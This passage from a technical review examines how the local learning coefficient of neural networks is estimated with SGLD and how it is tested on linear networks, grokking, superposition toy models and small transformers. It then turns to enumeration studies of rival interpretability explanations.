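$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\Big) + \text{noise},$$
where the noise has variance η for each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and discard the early part of the run, called burn-in, when the sampler is still spreading out from w*.
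5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

One such run is called a chain. Researchers usually run several chains from the same starting point, because a large difference between their results shows that something is wrong. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

If η is small enough and the chain long enough, the sampler should visit each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to

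$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

### The pull sets a hidden resolution

A quadratic loss shows what the pull does to the estimate. If the loss is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the sampled weights have a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average loss is h/2 times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

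Without the pull, each direction contributes exactly 1/2, so d directions give d/2, as they should. With the pull, a direction contributes close to 1/2 only if h is much larger than γ/(nβ). For a million samples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400. If γ = 100, the threshold is about 0.0014:

| Curvature h | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.495 |
| 0.014 | 0.455 |
| 0.0014 | 0.25 |
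| 0.00014 | 0.046 |
| 0.000014 | 0.005 |

The estimator therefore treats directions with a curvature well below 0.0014 as free, even though the loss rises along them. For the earlier loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂², the estimate is 0.50, while λ is 1. The estimate may be more useful to an interpreter who wants to ignore the second weight, but unlike λ, it depends on γ.

The threshold also depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the curvature along its weights, so a direction could move from the bottom half of the table to the top half without changing the function. Lau and colleagues report an experiment in which their estimates didn't change under rescaling, but this can hold only when few directions have curvatures near the threshold.

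### Choosing the step size

The formula above assumes infinitely small steps, but on a quadratic loss we can calculate the effect of a finite step. Each step removes a fraction a = η(nβh + γ)/2 of the distance to w* and adds fresh noise. The variance is then too large by a factor of 1/(1 − a/2). For the loss w₁² + w₂², with the same nβ and γ as before, a step size of 0.000001 gives an estimate of 1.04 instead of 1. A step size of 0.00001 gives 1.57, and the chain diverges above about 0.000028.

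Small steps cause the opposite error in shallow directions. The chain needs around 1/a steps to explore a direction properly. With η = 0.000001, that is about 14 steps for the loss w₁² + w₂², but about 10,000 for a direction with a curvature of 0.0014. If the chain stops sooner, that direction contributes too little to the estimate. A real network has both steep and shallow directions, so no single step size suits all of them. Preconditioned samplers reduce the problem by giving each weight its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients.

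Mini-batches add further noise that this calculation leaves out, but on a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD was as accurate as a sampler that uses gradients from the full dataset.

### Deep linear networks

Researchers mainly test the estimates on deep linear networks, because the exact coefficients are known for networks of any size. Lau and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) generated random linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and compared the estimated coefficients with the exact values. The two agreed closely across the whole range, both at a known minimum of the true loss and at minima found by ordinary training.

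*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) pointed out that this test was weaker than it seems. The formula gives the lowest λ among all the optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the value at the particular weights being tested. For example, if the product of two 2 by 2 matrices is zero, λ is 3/2 when both have rank 1, but 2 when one is zero and the other is invertible. In the second case, a perfect sampler would return 2 and seem wrong, while one that was a quarter too low would return 3/2 and seem right.

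Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that avoids this. They start with simple matrices containing only zeros and ones, for which they can work out the local coefficient, and then apply a random change of basis to every layer. This makes the weights look arbitrary but leaves λ unchanged. For the most degenerate weights, where the lowest value is the right one, the method works for networks of up to about 100 million parameters. For less degenerate weights, they have to solve a series of optimisation problems, which limits them to about 10,000 parameters.

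They tested five samplers, running each for a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarding the first 90%. At the most degenerate weights, every sampler was right on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Two preconditioned versions, based on the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. These two versions also ranked networks more accurately, which matters more than the absolute value in most applications.

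SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima and was accurate elsewhere. The two preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated it at the less degenerate minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. Either pattern would exaggerate the fall in λ when a network becomes more degenerate, so holding the sampler's settings fixed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD produces huge spikes in the loss or fails to return a number. In a small transformer trained on text, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning.

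### No guarantee of convergence

No theorem guarantees that these samplers work on neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing proofs and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, typically no faster than linearly. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows linearly only when N = 1, and a single-layer network has no degeneracy to measure.

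The sampler can diverge on the loss w⁴. With nβ = 72,400 and η = 0.00001, the gradient part of each step is about −1.45w³. Once w is more than about 1.2 from zero, the step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. From w = 2 the sampler jumps to −9.6 and then to about 1,260. But it is stable near zero, and most of the weights it should visit are within about 0.1 of zero. A chain that starts at the minimum can therefore give a good estimate long before it reaches the region where it would diverge. The good results on linear networks may have a similar explanation, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard this success as an open theoretical problem.

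### Harder singularities

Linear networks are also an unusually easy case. Their λ is always half the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy. In general, λ can be lower. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever w₂ is zero, which is one condition and would give λ = 1/2, but λ at the origin is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks therefore don't show how degenerate a model can be.

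Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested SGLD on such models, using the exact values from their algorithm for networks with two parameters. For the networks that square their activations, the results were:

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

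The estimates fall with depth, as they should, but by a factor of 113 instead of 31. With two layers, λ is 0.188 for a network that cubes its activations and 0.150 for one that raises them to the fourth power, but the estimates are in the wrong order, at 0.081 and 0.093. For some of the deepest networks SGLD returned no number.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and better ones might have worked well. Their chains were probably too short. With η = 0.00001, noise alone moves a weight about 0.3 from its starting point in 10,000 steps, while their pull of γ = 1 would let it move about 1. For the network with five layers, the loss near the origin grows like the 62nd power of the distance, so it is practically zero until the weights have moved most of that distance. The sampler would have hardly reached the region where the loss rises, so it would have recorded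 almost no increase. A chain like this would look normal unless its estimate were compared with the exact value.

### When the weights are not at a minimum

Because trained networks are rarely at a minimum, a sampler may find weights with a lower loss than w*. This makes the estimate too low, and the error can be large because the difference in loss is multiplied by nβ. If nβ is 72,400 and the sampler settles in a region where the loss is lower by 0.0001, the estimate falls by about 7. A negative estimate is a sign of this problem, because λ can't be negative. But if λ is in the thousands, the estimate could be too low by hundreds without anyone noticing. Using the behavioural loss instead of the training loss would avoid this problem.

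Estimates from such networks have still been useful, and Chen and Murfet attribute this to the estimates' insensitivity to weak patterns in the data. They find the patterns by putting the statistics of text in a table, with contexts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and taking its singular value decomposition. They argue that a model's gradients hardly respond to the weak patterns, so a sampler guided by those gradients explores the loss landscape for data without these patterns. The trained weights may be close to a minimum of that landscape even if they aren't at a minimum of the landscape for the full data.

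A model with one weight shows how this could work. Suppose the weight handles a pattern of strength s that the network hasn't learned yet. The loss is s²(w − 1)²/2, and training stopped at w = 0. With nβ = 72,400 and γ = 100, a pattern with s = 0.0037 changes the estimate by only −0.005, because the γ term pulls w back toward its starting point and keeps it close to zero. If the pattern is ten times as strong, the sampler moves about halfway to w = 1 and the estimate changes by −37.

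The argument therefore justifies an estimate only if the patterns the network hasn't learned yet are weak, and β determines what counts as weak. Chen and Murfet note that researchers often choose a value other than 1/log n because the sampler behaves better. Watanabe's theorem allows this as long as β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the dataset grows. On any actual dataset, however, two values of β can give different estimates, each at its own resolution.

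### ResNet18, where nobody knows the answer

For most networks there is no exact value to check the estimates against. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) led to lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images. Penalising large weights also lowered the estimates. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

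Lau and colleagues say that these estimates can't be calibrated and are only useful for comparing networks in a shared context. Even then, a difference between two estimates can have more than one cause. A higher learning rate may lead to a minimum with more free directions, which would lower λ. It may also lead to one where the same directions are less steep, which would leave λ unchanged but push more of these directions below the sampler's threshold. The estimate falls in both cases. Running the sampler again with different values of γ would help distinguish them, because a truly free direction contributes nothing at any γ.

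### Compression as an independent check

A network with many redundant weights should be easy to compress. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this to check LLC estimates without knowing the true values. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models mainly by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This limit is generous, since an increase of 0.5 means that the probability a model gives to the correct next token falls by about 40% on a typical token.

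They prove that a code for sending data needs about λ log n more than the theoretical minimum if the sender has to describe the model first. The link to rounding is less formal. A grid with spacing s divides the space of d weights into cells of volume $s^d$. If a cell can be as large as the low-loss region, whose volume is about $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, then each weight needs

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

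bits. But a cell with the same volume as the low-loss region need not fit inside it. For the loss w₁² in three dimensions, λ is 1/2, and at ε = 0.000001 the formula allows a spacing of 0.1. Rounding w₁ to a grid that coarse can raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 2,500 times the limit. Evenly spaced rounding can't take advantage of the two free directions by being coarse in those and fine in the other.

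Over a large part of training, the number of bits nevertheless rose linearly with the LLC estimate, and the linear fit explained at least 98% of the variance for the models they tested. They left some checkpoints out of the fits, including the last one for the smallest model, where they suspected training had become unstable.

Training time is an obvious confounder, because the LLC estimates rise steadily during training in all but the smallest models, and so does the number of values needed. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. Anything else that grew steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. The evidence would be more convincing if the LLC and the number of values moved together when the LLC fell, or across models at the same stage of training.

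Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. The expected trend also appeared when they added random noise in proportion to each weight, but it was less clear when they added the same amount of noise to every weight. Removing attention heads gave curves too uneven to compare.

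The sampler's settings raise a further doubt. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with four chains of only 100 or 200 steps, and one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor. The threshold γ/(nβ) is then 10, about 7,000 times higher than in the earlier example. If the chains reach their target distribution, a direction with curvature h well below 10 contributes about h/20, so the estimate adds up the curvatures of all such directions instead of counting them. The effect of rounding the weights also depends on the sum of the curvatures. Rounding with spacing s adds an error with variance of about s²/12 to each weight, which raises a quadratic loss by s²/24 times that sum.

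If most of a model's curvature is in directions below the threshold, the estimate and the rounding test could therefore agree because both respond to total curvature. In Urdshals and colleagues' theory, how far a model compresses depends mainly on degeneracy rather than curvature. Repeating the estimates with a much lower γ/(nβ) would test whether curvature explains the agreement, but they report that β = 1/log n is too small for stable estimates in their setting. They also name sensitivity to the sampler's settings as a main limitation.

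## Training studies: whether the coefficient changes when the mechanism does

If λ reflects how much mechanism a network contains, it should change when training builds a mechanism or replaces one. λ should rise when a network starts using weights it previously ignored, because the network loses free directions. It should fall when a network replaces a memorised table with a general rule, because the network then needs less information to do the same job. The direction of the change is therefore not enough to tell what happened inside the network.

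Since a change of coordinates preserves λ, two checkpoints with different values can't be the same solution in different coordinates. But the difference doesn't show what changed, and estimates of λ can also move just because some directions become steeper. Training studies therefore pair the LLC curve with other evidence, such as a picture of the weights, accuracy on new examples, or the effect of removing a component.

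### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

The small network that compresses six features into two numbers is a good test case because researchers can draw what it has learned. Each feature has an arrow in the plane, and the arrows of the features that the network represents form a regular polygon. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* uses the exact λ and loss of the pentagon and the hexagon to predict when a Bayesian learner should switch between them. The hexagon has the lower loss and the higher λ, so the learner should prefer it only when data are plentiful. With n samples, the two free energies are equal when

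$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75.$$

The left side is the hexagon's advantage in loss. The right side is the penalty for its higher λ plus a penalty from the prior, which disfavours the hexagon's larger weights. The solution is n ≈ 601. When the researchers drew weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 samples.

The agreement depends on a factor of two that the paper doesn't explain. Its probability model halves the squared error, but its loss doesn't. Halving the error would move the prediction to about 1,300 samples, so the sampler presumably used the full squared error.

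The researchers then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 samples, starting close to a square. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly as the arrows rearranged. The estimate of λ rose sharply at each drop. For example, when one kind of square became a pentagon, the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 and the estimate rose by about 2. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate squares, so only the direction of these jumps is reliable.

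Some runs moved from the pentagon to the variant with the same λ as the hexagon. In this variant, the network outputs a constant for the sixth feature instead of ignoring it. The constant is 1/12, the feature's average value, because the feature is active a sixth of the time and averages 1/2 when active. λ therefore rises by 1.5 whether the network learns to represent the sixth feature or learns only its average value.

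Gradient descent also only partly followed the Bayesian prediction. With 1,000 samples, a Bayesian learner prefers the hexagon, but the researchers never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during training. They propose a weaker link, in which every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. They couldn't determine whether two of the transitions they observed have Bayesian counterparts.

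An informal replication posted to an online forum in 2026 was much less encouraging. It trained a similar network from 20 random starts with identical settings and looked for a jump in effective rank from about 1.81 to 2.00, when the network begins to use its two hidden dimensions equally. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the textbook plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimate of λ was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But the rise in λ coincided with this late jump, not with the emergence of individual features, which happened much earlier, around step 700.

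The low success rate is consistent with the original study, in which only about a quarter of the 30 runs from a near-square start made any transition. Published figures of a single run can make these transitions look more regular than they are, but in the replication, as in the original study, the estimate rises when one happens.

Its second, more damaging result comes from varying the sparsity of the data, which is the chance that a feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents only two features, one for each hidden dimension, so it never has to fit in extra ones and no jump occurs. The LLC estimate still drifted about three times as much as it did at the usual sparsity of 0.7. It should have stayed fairly steady if it responded only to such jumps. The author concludes that drift in the LLC is not a reliable signal of circuit formation.

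This comparison is an imperfect control, though, because a network that learns to represent two features has still built a mechanism, and λ should rise when it does. The data also differ, since each feature is present 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and only 30% of the time at 0.7. At 0.3, an error in a feature's weights therefore adds to the loss about 2.3 times as often, which makes the landscape steeper. The sampler's estimate grows with steepness in shallow directions, so this could account for much of the threefold difference. If so, the replication shows a weakness in the estimates rather than in λ itself, although researchers have only the estimates to work with.

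This is one informal study of one small model, so it deserves less weight than the mathematics it tests. But it shows that the total change in the estimated coefficient over training is poor evidence that a particular mechanism formed. A change that coincides with an independently observed event, across many random initializations, is much better evidence.

### From memorising to generalising

Networks that learn modular addition sometimes memorise their training examples first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, is a useful test because the training loss is close to zero both before and after, so a change in λ can't just reflect a better fit. λ should fall, because a table of answers takes more information to specify than a rule.

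A hackathon project in October 2023 tested this on networks with between about 500 and 8,000 neurons. For networks that had learned addition modulo a prime p, the estimated λ grew in proportion to p. For comparison, the project also trained networks on an operation whose answers were random, except that the order of the two inputs didn't matter. These networks could only memorise the answers, and their estimated λ grew roughly with p², as did the number of answers they had to store. The estimates, made from the training data alone, therefore distinguished networks that had learned a rule from networks that had memorised answers.

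Estimates of the local learning coefficient, λ, were similar for networks that used different numbers of circles to represent their inputs. For the largest prime, networks used between four and seven circles, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. A researcher analyzing these networks would list four parts for one and seven for another. If λ measured the length of that list, the estimates should have differed by much more.

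In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimate through training in much more detail. They trained networks with 1,024 neurons that square their inputs on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random starts. The estimate peaked while the networks could answer only their training examples, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose.

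Cullen and colleagues also tracked the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measures total curvature. Up to the end of the transition, it rose and fell almost exactly as the LLC did, so one could have detected grokking with curvature instead. Once the network generalised, the LLC estimate kept falling until it levelled off, while total curvature began to rise.

This separation is evidence that the estimate isn't merely a measure of total curvature. Suppose ten directions each have a curvature equal to the sampler's threshold. Each contributes 0.25 to the estimate, for a total of 2.5. If nine of them become flat and the tenth becomes 20 times as steep, total curvature doubles but the estimate falls to 0.48. Cullen and colleagues similarly interpret their curves as showing that the network concentrates its function in fewer, steeper directions after it has generalised.

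Their formulas for λ support the story less well than their measurements. For a typical generalising solution with K neurons, they derive

$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2},$$

which is 80,896 for p = 53 and K = 1,024. The network has 162,816 weights, so the effective parameter count is 161,792, and the only redundancy is one rescaling per neuron. For a memorising solution, their bounds put λ between about 2,800 and 27,000. Taken at face value, λ should therefore at least triple when the network generalises.

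The figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising value comes from a model in which only the output weights can change. Cullen and colleagues also describe the generalising value as a reference point, and note that λ is lower if the trained network effectively has fewer than K distinct neurons. The network would need to have effectively no more than 343 distinct neurons for λ to fall below even the upper bound for memorising. That may well happen, but the evidence for a fall would then come from the sampler, not the formulas.

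The formula predicts that λ grows in proportion to width, and the estimates confirm it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with spare neurons added. The hackathon project found only a slight increase with network size, but it used a different architecture. Growth with width is a problem for anyone hoping to infer a mechanism's complexity from λ. Networks of every width learned the same task, so one twice as wide would have twice the coefficient while giving the same answers.

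If λ helps to determine which solution a network moves to, it might also help to predict when the network moves. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used a law from chemistry to propose that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on how far its free energy drops. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The data showed a trend, but it explained little of the variation between runs. Lakkapragada considers the trend consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed predicts a slope of the opposite sign. A repeat with 60 superposition networks was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

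The weak result isn't surprising. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. λ contains no information about the corresponding barrier, and Lakkapragada's goals for future work include finding a way to estimate it.

Lakkapragada also trained separate networks on tasks that require different amounts of structure. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a layer of width r, λ should be r(200 − r)/2. The estimates followed a curve of this shape but were about 12% too low at r = 50. For autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, the estimate grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of dimensions in the data. So λ tends to increase with the amount of structure a network needs, at least when everything else stays the same.

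The estimates fit the theory less well for polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, each of which matters, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials become equivalent when the inputs are restricted to a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, and they can agree on all 500 training samples only if the degree is at least 500. At lower degrees, a likelier reason is that high powers hardly affect the output. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the tenth power is never more than 0.001, so the sampler can change its coefficient a lot with little effect on the loss.

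### Stages in a small language model

Nobody knows in advance which solutions a language model will pass through, so *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses the LLC to decide where in training to look for changes. The researchers trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on a large collection of text. They estimated λ at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages, and they then searched each one for changes in what the network did and how it did it.

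| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

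A single mechanism forms over the third and fourth stages. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr" again. A head in the first layer has marked each token with the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Dr". An induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that mark and predicts that "Okafor" will come next. The estimate fell slightly while the first half of this mechanism was forming and rose while the second half was forming. The researchers suggest that the fall may have to do with interactions between heads, but they don't explain it.

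The circuit also began to form before the stages that contain it. During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the circuit started to read from and write to the same directions, although neither their attention patterns nor the network's outputs had measurably changed. The stage boundaries therefore mark when a mechanism becomes prominent rather than when it starts to form.

A few of the matches between stages and mechanisms are precise. The network's predictions came closest to the statistics of adjacent tokens almost exactly at the first boundary, then moved away as the network learned longer patterns. Training runs from other random starts also gave similar stages. However, with enough measurements, something will change in any long stretch of training, so matches found only by searching would be weaker evidence. A stronger test would compare these boundaries with ones placed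 at random.

The estimates are too low to be full parameter counts. Over training, the estimate rises by about 58, which corresponds to an effective parameter count of 116. That is far too few numbers to record the statistics of English word pairs. The sampler's strong pull makes the estimates stable, but it also means that only the steepest directions count in full. The curve can still indicate when the landscape changes, but its height isn't the number of parameters that an explanation of the network would need.

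A second experiment in the same paper shows that a fall in λ need not mean a better mechanism. A transformer with about 50,000 weights saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. The estimate of λ rose by 21 while the network learned to always answer zero, the best guess without looking at the examples. It rose by another 149 as the network learned to infer the rule from the examples. Over the next 280,000 steps it fell by 56, while the loss improved only slightly and the network got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

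During that fall, many of the weights that scale the network's running vector just before its output went to zero, which the researchers think explains part of the fall. These zero weights create the same kind of redundancy as a neuron's zero outgoing weights, and a researcher could find them by inspecting the weights. In this network, the LLC showed clear boundaries that statistics from the Hessian, which measure curvature, did not.

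The researchers call their evidence suggestive and say that a causal link between degeneracy and development has yet to be shown. Existing theories mostly predict that λ increases during training, so the decreases are not fully explained. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (Nasufi, 2024) also found that the LLC decreased as small transformers learned more structured solutions, in which different heads did different jobs.

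### One attention head and one kind of text

A coefficient for the whole network doesn't show which part of it has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, addressed this by restricting the measurement in two ways. They can hold every weight fixed except those of one attention head, so that the volume of low-loss weights is measured over that head's weights alone. They can also measure the loss on a different kind of text from the training text. The sampler needs little modification to update only the chosen weights and compute the loss on the chosen text.

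Wang and colleagues applied this to the same kind of two-layer transformer. The coefficient curves for the different heads started out similar and then diverged. They sorted the curves with a standard clustering algorithm and, independently, classified the heads by what they did. The two groupings agreed. For example, induction heads had curves of one shape, and heads that mainly stored common phrases had curves of another.

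In the second layer, heads with a short description, such as induction heads and a head that matches brackets, had low coefficients. Heads that had memorised many phrases had high coefficients, which tended to rise with the number of phrases. This fits the grokking results, where a table of answers also had a higher λ than a rule. The second-layer pattern is the best evidence so far that λ can correspond to the length of an explanation, although it comes from eight heads in one layer of one small architecture.

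Changing the text was a more demanding test because Wang and colleagues could predict the results. Computer code repeats variable names and syntax, which suits induction heads, but contains few of the phrases common in ordinary prose. They expected measuring the loss on code to raise the coefficients of induction heads and lower those of phrase-storing heads, and it did.

The coefficient also revealed a difference between the network's two induction heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't been looking for. The heads' coefficients were nearly identical on the original mixture of text, but one was clearly higher on code. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters,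 while for the other they were less tied to syntax.

The refined coefficient also led Wang and colleagues to a new circuit. A single attention head can predict some simple three-token patterns, but longer patterns may require heads in both layers to work together. They reasoned that this should begin in the third stage, when a two-layer network stops behaving like a one-layer network, and that it might displace some of what the heads had learned about simpler patterns. To test this, they measured each head's coefficient on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can only produce the simpler patterns, and compared it with the coefficient on ordinary text. They report evidence of a circuit that predicts the longer patterns, and corroborate it with other interpretability methods.

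Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of the heads is probably right, not that their values are accurate. Using new text adds another difficulty, because weights trained on one kind of text are unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on another. They did compare the results with those from the Hessian and from removing heads, and they repeated some of the analysis with other random starts.

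Measuring one head at a time also hides any redundancy between heads. For the loss (u + v)², holding u fixed leaves a single minimum in v, so λ for v is 1/2, and holding v fixed gives 1/2 for u as well. These values add up to 1, but λ for the whole model is 1/2. If two heads can divide a task between them in many ways, each will seem fully determined when the other is held fixed. The refined coefficient would then not reveal that the division a researcher finds is arbitrary.

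## Enumeration studies: competing explanations of a network whose weights are fixed

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation of how it works and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. The networks learned simple functions of two bits, such as AND, OR and XOR (exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1). Each trained network's weights stayed fixed during the search, so its rival explanations all describe the same weights.

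An explanation here consists of an algorithm built from logic gates and a mapping between those gates and the neurons that carry them out. Two explanations conflict if they have the same purpose and level of detail but differ in the algorithm or in its location.

### Two ways to search

Some researchers start with a circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by listing the circuits in a network, deleting everything outside each one, and keeping those that still gave the right answer on every test example. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron, layer by layer, and accepted an assignment if a single cut-off separated the activations for which the gate should output 1 from those for which it should output 0.

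Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For XOR, there are 56 formulas of suitable depth using AND, OR and NOT. Méloux and colleagues tested them with interchange interventions, in which they ran the network on two different inputs and copied the activations of certain neurons from one run into the other. If those neurons hold an intermediate value of the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when that value is swapped. They accepted a mapping between the algorithm and the neurons only if the outputs matched for every pair of inputs.

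In one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 85 working circuits. Each circuit had an average of 536 acceptable interpretations, for a total of 45,543. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

### One circuit with 24 interpretations

Méloux and colleagues give full lists for a second XOR network of the same size. One of its circuits has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 interpretations. If we call the neurons in its second hidden layer P and Q, the cut-offs in the list show where their activations must lie:

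| Input bits | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is 1 | Below 0.151 | Above 0.987 |
| Both are 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 |
| Both are 1 | Above 0.397 | Below 0.777 |

Each neuron has three levels of activation, but a logic gate has only two outputs, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for each neuron. If the threshold for P is 0.151, P is 1 only when the bits are equal, and the output is NOT P regardless of Q. If the thresholds are instead 0.397 for P and 0.987 for Q, Q is 1 only when exactly one bit is 1, and the output equals Q regardless of P. These explanations differ on which neuron the answer comes from, but both fit every activation.

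The figure of 24 is somewhat inflated because it counts gates as different even if they differ only for signal combinations that never occur. If we merge such gates, six interpretations remain.

On this network, the algorithm-first search found only 12 mappings, spread over four of the 56 formulas, while the circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations. Two of the four formulas are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped, so only six of the mappings are distinct. All six use the same neuron to detect that both bits are 1, but either of two other neurons can signal that at least one bit is 1. The two searches cover different sets of algorithms, but the contrast suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from tests that never intervene on the labeled neurons.

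### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

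The number of explanations fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four functions. Training to a lower loss made little difference. Even some untrained networks, whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, had more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. The ambiguity therefore isn't limited to two-bit tasks, although the part they searched was as small as the other networks.

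### When either of two causes is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is behind many of the field's failures. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about a network, including how changing an activation would affect it. The problem of finding an explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error.

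If several explanations are tied, a method's result depends on incidental settings. The tied explanations can also make different predictions on new data. Ties could therefore explain why interpretability results often change with small changes in procedure and fail to generalise. But the paper names three other causes of failure: sampling error, a set of allowed explanations that all fit badly, and measurements that don't match the claim. It opens with the example of a language model with random weights whose activations seem to encode whether a film review is positive, and attributes this to sampling error and mismatched measurements rather than to a tie.

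For methods that intervene on a network, the paper attributes competing explanations to overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. In its example, two neurons A and B both copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces this behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which play identical roles.

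Intervening on the neurons does distinguish the circuits. If we set A to 1 when x is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. Adding more tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

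### Rival circuits in language models

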